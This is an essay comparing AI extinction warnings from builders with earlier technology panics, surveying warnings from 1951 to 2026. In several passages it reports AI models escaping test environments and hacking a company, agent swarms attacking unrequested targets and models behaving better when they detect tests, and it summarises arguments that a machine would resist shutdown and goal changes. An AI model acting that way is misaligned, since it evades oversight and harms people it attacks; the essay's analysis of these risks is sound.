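# Technologists as the source of AI alarm: what it means that the builders are the ones warning

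## What a moral panic is and who started the past ones

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating or planning. Some of the people who research and build these machines have said publicly that a more advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people, a possibility known as extinction risk. Sociologists and psychologists have studied many earlier alarms about new technologies, including novels, radio, comic books, television and games. In most of them, the worried people were clergy, parents, journalists, politicians and campaigners, while the people who made the product told the public not to worry. With AI, many of the gravest warnings come from insiders, meaning people with first-hand technical knowledge from researching or building AI, whether or not a company still employs them.

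### The sociologists' terms

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values that is out of proportion to the harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the idea its classic form in a 1972 book about the British reaction to fights at seaside towns between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In his description, which Garland quotes in full in *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat, and the mass media stereotype it. Then "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" defend society's morals against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the trouble fades or gets worse. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils".

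Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this description into a checklist in 1994, and Garland sets out its five marks. The first is concern, meaning that some reported conduct or event makes people anxious. The second is hostility toward the culprits, whom people come to see as folk devils. The third is consensus, meaning that the reaction is broad and unified. The fourth is disproportion, meaning that people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up suddenly and can die down as fast. In a later edition of *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) loosen the consensus mark considerably, allowing that most panics affect only some sectors of a society and leave others bewildered.

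Garland thinks the checklist leaves out a feature that mattered to Cohen, the sense that the trouble is a symptom of wider moral decline. His example is the reaction to a run of fatal shootings in Britain in early 2007. Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, moved in a single press release from gun crime to obesity, binge drinking, children's allergies and the shortage of organ donors.

The term "moral panic" is an awkward fit for fear of extinction. A reference article from the publisher EBSCO, which sorts panics into grassroots, elite-engineered and interest-group kinds, limits the term to threats to values, and so excludes the anxiety that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Goode and Ben-Yehuda are less strict. They think fear of terrorism could qualify, but they require a folk devil, meaning somebody to blame. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology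 Panics*, uses a looser idea, the technology panic, which she defines as a time when the general population is intensely worried about a certain technology. Worry about AI could easily meet that definition, but the word "panic" would then no longer imply that the worry is excessive.

To call something a panic is to say that the alarm is excessive. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), reviews almost fifty years of argument over the concept and concludes that due proportion "cannot be judged scientifically". Garland concedes that the extent of a problem is always open to dispute, but says solid evidence sometimes brings broad agreement. With comic books, a sceptic could at least check years later whether the readers had turned to crime. Nobody can wait and run that check on extinction, so anyone who calls the AI warnings a panic has already taken a view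 on how large the risk is.

The American sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" in 1963 for a person or group that campaigns to have some behaviour or thing condemned or banned. It can describe people who raise an alarm whether or not they are right. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of police officers who monitor cannabis cafés in Rotterdam, explains that Becker had two types in mind. Rule creators, such as the crusading reformer, want a new prohibition, and rule enforcers, such as the police, apply it, usually with less naivety and more pragmatism.

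A claims-maker is anyone who publicly asserts that something is a social problem and presses for action. In the essays collected by the sociologist Joel Best (1989), social problems emerge through the efforts of claims-makers, and the way they characterize a problem shapes how policymakers and the public respond. Donileen Loseke adds that audiences decide whose claims are believable and important, and that claims from people at the bottom of the "hierarchy of credibility" go unheard. AI insiders are near the top of that hierarchy, at least on the subject of AI. They are claims-makers, and those who ask for laws or bans are also moral entrepreneurs.

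### Who spoke in five past panics

The American campaign against horror comics, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda date to 1948–56, involved most of the kinds of participants Cohen describes. A newspaper editorial by Sterling North had attacked comics in 1940 to little effect. In 1948 Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who worked with young offenders, told a convention of his colleagues that comics caused delinquency, and gave examples of boys who had read them and turned to crime. Some towns burned comics in public. The Catholic Church was probably the most hostile institution, although some 2,000 of its parishes had bought Bible comics during the war from EC, which later published *Tales from the Crypt*.

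In 1954 Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* and put his case to a Senate subcommittee. Bill Gaines, who ran EC, also testified. Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover that showed a man with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether Gaines thought it was in good taste. "Yes sir, I do for the cover of a horror comic," Gaines replied, and explained that bad taste would have meant holding the head higher, so that the blood showed. The publishers adopted a code of standards that year, many distributors refused comics without its stamp, and of EC's series only *Mad* survived. A parallel campaign in Britain led to an Act of Parliament in 1955. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that no one in the British campaign produced any systematic evidence that horror comics had corrupted a single reader.

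Four other American panics ran on similar lines.

| Panic | Who led the alarm | What they knew about | Relation to the makers | What the makers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, late 1920s and 1930s | William Short, a clergyman who urged the Payne Fund Studies of films and the young | Ministry and campaigning; psychologists, sociologists and education researchers did the studies | Outside critic of the studios | Hollywood's trade body said the studios could police themselves, under a code they adopted in 1930 |
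| Comics, 1948–56 | Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist | Young offenders | Outside critic of the publishers | Gaines defended his covers as fit for the genre |
| Dungeons and Dragons (a fantasy role-playing game), 1980s | Patricia Pulling, whose son had killed himself in 1982 | Her own loss; a psychiatrist, Thomas Radecki, took up the cause | Sued the publisher | Gary Gygax, the game's co-creator, called it make-believe and compared it to Monopoly, which bankrupts nobody |
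| Rock lyrics, 1985 | The Parents Music Resource Center, whose founders included the wives of a senator and a cabinet member | Parenthood and Washington politics | Pressed record companies for warning labels | The musician Frank Zappa told senators that the demands were like treating dandruff by decapitation |
| Violent video games, 1990s to 2011 | Politicians such as Senator Joseph Lieberman and lawyers such as Jack Thompson | Politics and law; psychologists supplied research on aggression | Legislated against the makers and sued them | Trade associations said that games were free speech and that nobody had proved harm |

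In each case the makers defended the product. They often made concessions afterwards, such as a production code for films, a stamp for comics, a sticker for records and age ratings for games, but they offered these to satisfy worried parents, without agreeing that the product was dangerous. The video game makers also won in court. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the law down on free-speech grounds in 2011, by seven votes to two (Magid, 2024, *They Built What?!*).

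The experts who joined in knew about children, audiences, or crime. Wertham could not have drawn a comic, but that skill would not have settled the claim at issue, which was that a product damaged the mind of the child who consumed it. Joe Stuessy, a music professor who testified at the 1985 Senate hearing on rock lyrics, is a partial exception, though his claim about heavy metal was also about its effect on listeners. The makers' silence about danger therefore tells us little, because they had a commercial reason to deny it and no special knowledge of child psychology that would have given the denial much weight.

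Extinction risk is a different kind of claim, because much of it concerns what the machine itself might do. The engineers' knowledge is directly relevant to that, whereas a film director's knowledge of lenses was never relevant to juvenile crime.

These five cases are illustrations, not a representative sample. *Social media and moral panics* mentions others that would have served, including penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and the "video nasties". Such lists are also biased, because alarms that proved right tend to be recorded in the history of public health instead of the history of panics. A list of panics therefore makes alarm look foolish.

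Some episodes do not fit the pattern. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, an advocacy paper that argues against new AI rules, Grady and Castro count "legacy industry" among the usual alarmists. Their examples include the abbot Johannes Trithemius, who defended scribes against the printing press, and the American musicians' union, which fought recorded sound. The union comes closest to the case of AI, because its members made the records they were warning about. Its leader, James Petrillo, complained that the musician was the only worker of the mechanical age who built the machine that destroyed him. But he was warning about unemployment. In 1942 the union forbade its members to record, and it later gradually lifted the ban in return for royalties.

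Garland gives a stranger example, in which the producers of Acid House records, a style of electronic dance music, tried to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves because outrage was free publicity. Makers have sometimes wanted the alarm, so a frightening statement from a manufacturer is not proof of candour.

### How researchers join an alarm

Scientists appear in most of these stories, and their presence can make the alarm look better founded than it was. Orben explains their involvement with a four-stage cycle, named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever. In the first stage, panic creation, a technology spreads, people link it to a change in society that already troubles them, and worry builds. In the second, political outsourcing, politicians take up the worry, which lets them look tough on an industry and protective of children,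 and ask scientists for answers. In the third, wheel reinvention, researchers start almost from nothing because they have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology. They ask whether the new one is addictive or makes children violent, treat all children as alike, and only gradually ask which children are affected and by which content. In the fourth, a newer technology arrives before the evidence can guide policy, and the cycle starts again.

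Orben's opening example is radio. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Many parents today, she remarks, would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for a radio play. But in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She thought many consumed these dramas much as an alcoholic drinks. Researchers later asked nearly the same question about comic books, television, video games and social media.

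Evidence did little to steer these debates once they had begun. An American task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not raise aggression. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals against playing down television's influence merely because the literature lacked statistically validated research.

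Orben's explanation is mostly about incentives. A panic brings a field funding, prestige and the chance to help vulnerable people. She also reports, but declines to pursue, a harsher argument that a science dependent on public worry has to maintain a sense of crisis whatever the data show. Her cycle seems to fit the panics from television onwards, when the public worried first and scientists then came in to study the worry. It fits radio and comics less well. Wertham raised the alarm about comics before politicians did, and Orben herself says that scientific commentators played only a small role in both debates.

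### When the makers raise the alarm

Grady and Castro place generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and music on request, in this tradition, and they advise policymakers to hold off until the hysteria passes. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes the point more gently, saying there would be precedent for at least some of today's worries about AI fading as people get used to it. This argument relies on the track record of past alarms, and it is fair for many worries about AI. It gets weaker the less a new alarm resembles the old ones, and the warnings of extinction differ from them in several ways.

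The timing of some AI alarm doesn't fit Grady and Castro's model. In the model's first stage, hardly anyone beyond the inventors and specialists knows about the technology, and fear stays low until word spreads. Some AI insiders were already afraid at that stage, years before most people had used a chatbot. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. Building a system is not the same as growing up with one, but if familiarity generally calms people, the insiders should be the calmest of all.

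The insiders also fear for themselves, because nobody is immune to the extinction they warn about. By contrast, Orben notes that the critics in technology panics usually worry about some other group, most often children, and are "interestingly immune" to the harm they describe. Magid lists seven questions that people have asked about new technologies since the reed pen, on children, bodies, morality, privacy, mental faculties, jobs and relationships. None of them is about human survival.

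One of the past alarms that Grady and Castro mock came from an insider, though they do not point this out. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000.

If the comics publisher William Gaines had told Senator Kefauver in 1954 that his comics might ruin every child in America, the senators would have wanted to know why he was still printing them. Some might have suspected a stunt to sell more, while others would surely have thought he must have a reason to say it. AI insiders who warn about their own products put listeners in the same position, which raises the question of why it matters that the warning comes from the makers.

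## Who has warned about AI, from 1951 to 2026

### Early warnings, 1951 to 2000

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) begins with Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said it calmly and asked nobody to stop. He expected the kind of opposition Galileo had met, and more from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a people who have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and supplant them.

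In 1960 Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who founded the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, argued in *Science* that a machine that learns might act too fast for anyone to step in. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His worst case was a machine trained on war games, which might win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including their country's survival.

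Wiener's evidence included a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine is not a genie and has no will. So in 1960 the person who had built the program was the one telling the public not to worry, as the comics publishers had done.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea that the argument now relies on most. In 1965 he wrote that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was in favour of building it, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival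 depended on doing so soon. In notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" ought to read "extinction".

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people would hand over to computers decisions that call for wisdom and compassion, such as those of a judge or a therapist. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book with contempt and called it moralistic.

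In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy warned about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. He feared that all three might copy themselves, so that one mistake could spread without limit, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. He traced his worry to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed the same future.

None of these five men ran a company building what he feared. Weizenbaum was the only one known for a working AI program, and he was not worried about extinction.

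### The extinction argument

People outside the AI industry did much to turn these scattered remarks into a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He soon concluded that the likely result would be disaster, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to preventing it. He set out his reasons in a 2008 book chapter. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been writing on the subject since the early 2000s and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

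They argue, roughly, that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine might pursue something people would find worthless. Bostrom's example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Whatever its goal, staying switched on, preventing anyone from changing the goal, and acquiring resources would help the machine reach it. People could interfere with all of these, and they also occupy resources the machine could use. They also argue that it is very hard to write down a goal that covers everything people care about, as Wiener had seen, and that if the machine can improve its own design, as Good supposed, its makers may not get a second attempt.

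This argument had little basis in experience of building AI, because nobody in 2008 had built anything close to what it describes. It could have been wrong about real systems in ways that people could discover only by building them. For years most AI researchers ignored it, with a few exceptions. The third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, cited Yudkowsky in 2009. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

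After Bostrom's book, people with money took up the argument. Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in 2014 and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then an investor, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post quoted by The Obsolete Newsletter. At the end of that year, both helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, dates his own work on the risks to 2016. Some of the people who now warn about their own products were therefore worried about AI before they had any to sell.

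Most heads of large technology companies never joined these warnings. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication, surveyed their statements in late 2024 and found that Musk was the only Big Tech leader who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sold most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. The warnings came from companies founded to build human-level AI and were much rarer among companies in advertising, retail or chips.

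### Open letters and departures, 2023 to 2025

The first mass warning came in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a halt if the companies refused. The letter warned of propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation. Its signatories included Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the techniques behind modern AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but Altman and Amodei did not. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut the work down.

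Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 prize with Bengio, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that until recently he had thought general AI was decades away. He had now shortened his estimate. His complaint was about the technology, and he said at the time that Google had behaved responsibly.

At the end of the same month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority on a par with nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first, including Altman, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. It is still the broadest endorsement of the claim that AI could cause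 human extinction, partly because it was so short that signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, when it might come, or what to do about it.

The executives then grew quieter. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how well AI might turn out. The Obsolete Newsletter attributes this mostly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, but allows that the two men may have changed their minds.

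Meanwhile, people lower down began to leave. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build its technology safely. Lichtenberg nevertheless counts both departures among the warnings.

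Three weeks later thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They listed dangers from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but their demands were about speech. They wanted companies to drop agreements that barred criticism of the company over risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who went public when other routes had failed. The four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names.

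In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a stronger demand and a broader group of allies. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI.

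### The warnings of 2026

Amodei resumed his warnings in January 2026 with a 38-page essay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it described a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a message that "the world is in peril".

In July, current employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, issued a warning under their own names. By the end of the month, 1,171 of them had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week before its release, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand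 or control" the results. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the work.

The statement asks for a means of slowing AI development but leaves open when anyone should use it. It never mentions extinction and does not call for a pause. Some of the personal comments below the text go much further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of a deadly race and added, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* picked out commenters who had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not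 know what form the tools for slowing down should take.

Senior leaders also signed the letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several co-founders of Anthropic. Two outside non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development, Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" and Meta declined to comment. By then Hassabis had proposed an international standards body for new models, and Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed the idea. Three years earlier, Nadella had said he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level.

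Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then for some months at Anthropic. Some news reports called him a safety researcher, but Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had moved to safety work only a week before he quit. He had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and he left before his shares vested.

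He wrote in a thread on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he claimed, executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it very well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He asked lab researchers to call for different conditions, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

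Several former colleagues backed Coxon, which had not happened on this scale after earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the modern version of Good's explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two safety researchers at Anthropic, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

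Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in the same week. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, they would "permanently lose control of it" and most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the July hacking incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

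He proposed a plan in three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

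This would not halt training. Amodei also defended his refusal to support a pause in 2023. He thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The 2023 signatories could reply that they had asked for rules as well as research time, and that governments would have had three more years to write those rules.

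Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Musk, who now heads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and pointed to his own 2014 post. Hassabis was also supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk gave a full endorsement, since Altman took up only the first step and Musk endorsed no particular policy.

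In September over 100 AI experts signed a letter calling for independent oversight of the leading companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted new frontier models to start out disconnected from outside networks, and argued that the voluntary accord the companies had just signed at the White House was not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He blames the recent incidents on poor engineering, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

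In November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", while repeating that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response by the commentator thezvi, called Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. Coxon had by then joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors, and that Coxon said only political action would slow the companies down.

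### Four groups of speakers

The people who warned about AI had different jobs and asked for different things, so it helps to group them by the position they held when they spoke.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Examples | What they have asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Those who run or direct an AI company | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Outside evaluators, common standards and a coordinated slowdown, with development continuing |
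| Current employees | Researchers and engineers on a company's staff | Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Gao | Mostly the means to slow down; in 2024, protection for those who speak out |
| Departed or academic researchers | Those who have left a company, or work at a university | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sharma, Coxon | Oversight, an international body, or a ban on superintelligence |
| Outside theorists | Those who developed or spread the argument without building AI for a frontier lab | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Nate Soares | A halt, in the case of Yudkowsky and Soares |

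Some people have moved between the groups. Leike was among the departed researchers in May 2024 but signed the July 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Altman wrote his most serious warning before he had an AI company. Christiano was also a departed researcher before becoming a company director.

The press sometimes presents outside theorists as insiders, which they are not in the sense used here. A headline in Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* introduced Soares, the president of MIRI, as a former Google AI expert. He had been an engineer at Google and Microsoft, but his argument about extinction from AI is the one MIRI has made for years. Among executives, Amodei did AI research for years, whereas Altman and Musk came to AI as investors and founders and depend more on what their researchers tell them.

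The speakers also disagree about the odds. AI researchers call a person's stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe p(doom), and the figures are less comparable than they look:

- Coxon put the chance of human extinction at 10% within a decade.
- Hinton has said 10% to 20%, which Axios reports as the chance of extinction and Lichtenberg as the chance of catastrophe.
- Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction.
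- Soares thinks it more likely than not that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years.
- Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, said 70%, but that was if there is no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Free Press Journal attaches the same condition to Hubinger's figure, but his post, as Hindustan Times prints it, has no such condition. Axios notes that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can simply mean enormous uncertainty. Nobody calculated any of these numbers from data, and averaging them would be a mistake.

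### Clergy, parents and politicians

The traditional alarm-raisers have not been silent about AI. The question is whether they led, and the answer depends on the fear.

The clergy followed the technologists in warning about extinction. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note on AI, which took the danger to human survival seriously and attributed the concern to AI researchers. Benanti signed the superintelligence statement nine months later, following scientists who had been making the case for two years. Pope Leo XIV has mostly raised other concerns about AI. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That concern comes from a body of Catholic teaching that dates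 from 1891, not from engineers.

Politicians spoke up later still. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for his colleagues. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. When the New York City Council prepared for a hearing on AI in October, its speaker, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to testify and invited Coxon, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). In Orben's cycle, concern passes from the public to politicians to scientists, but here people with technical knowledge spoke first and politicians responded.

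Some politicians have even taken on the manufacturers' old role of resisting alarm about a product. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed because "whoever wins AI wins". In 1954, by contrast, Senator Kefauver challenged the publisher William Gaines, who defended his comics.

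Parents, more than technologists, made chatbots' harm to children a public issue. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, sued its maker, Character.AI, in October 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. This looks much more like the older panics, with a grieving parent, a named product, a worried senator and a company on the defensive, though the resemblance doesn't affect whether the parents are right. Technologists had noticed the general problem earlier. Weizenbaum described people's attachment to ELIZA in 1976, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that users might come to rely emotionally on one of its models.

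Workers worried about losing jobs to machines long before AI existed. Musicians had already gone on strike against recorded sound when Wiener warned the head of the American car workers' union about automatic factories in 1949. Local residents, and eventually the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, led the opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Electricity bills are among the main complaints.

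Technologists therefore came first on one group of fears, that AI might escape human control and kill people in vast numbers, though they share the credit with a philosopher, a self-taught writer and a Victorian novelist. Of all of them, Yudkowsky now comes closest to Becker's crusading reformer, although he spent most of his career on how to build such an AI safely and publicly called for a shutdown only in 2023. The insiders took up an argument that others had assembled, added what they had seen in their own laboratories, and repeated it from positions that made senators listen.

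## The case that warnings from builders are strong evidence

People who think the insiders' warnings deserve extra weight usually give one of two reasons. The argument from knowledge is that builders see what the systems do months before anyone else can. The argument from interest is that people rarely criticize the source of their income, so when they do, they probably mean it. Either argument can hold without the other. An accountant at an AI company who called its models dangerous would be speaking against her interest without knowing much about the models, while an engineer at a rival might know a great deal and have good reason to exaggerate.

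### What insiders can see

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, supported the argument from knowledge with an example from his own work. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' ability to notice when someone is testing them used to be science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That matters because companies judge a model's safety largely by testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that current techniques can push a model towards behaving better but do not reliably align it. His thread, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), also mentions the models that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

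Outsiders hear about developments inside AI companies late. On 8 September OpenAI told reporters that eleven days earlier it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In November at least 24 sources told Axios that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could not control their most advanced models, most of which the public had never used. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) quotes one researcher who expected that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

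The same Axios interviews also show the difficulty with this argument. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that some researchers at the two companies think people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it gets, while others want all training of new models to stop. These researchers presumably see much of the same evidence, so an outsider who decides to trust insiders still has to choose which ones to believe.

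The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when he has no opinions on the subject that he feels able to rely on. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can check experts in a similar way. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for legislators, suggests that a non-expert ask whether the arguments make sense, which expert seems more credible, which side more experts support, who has interests or biases, and what the experts' track records are.

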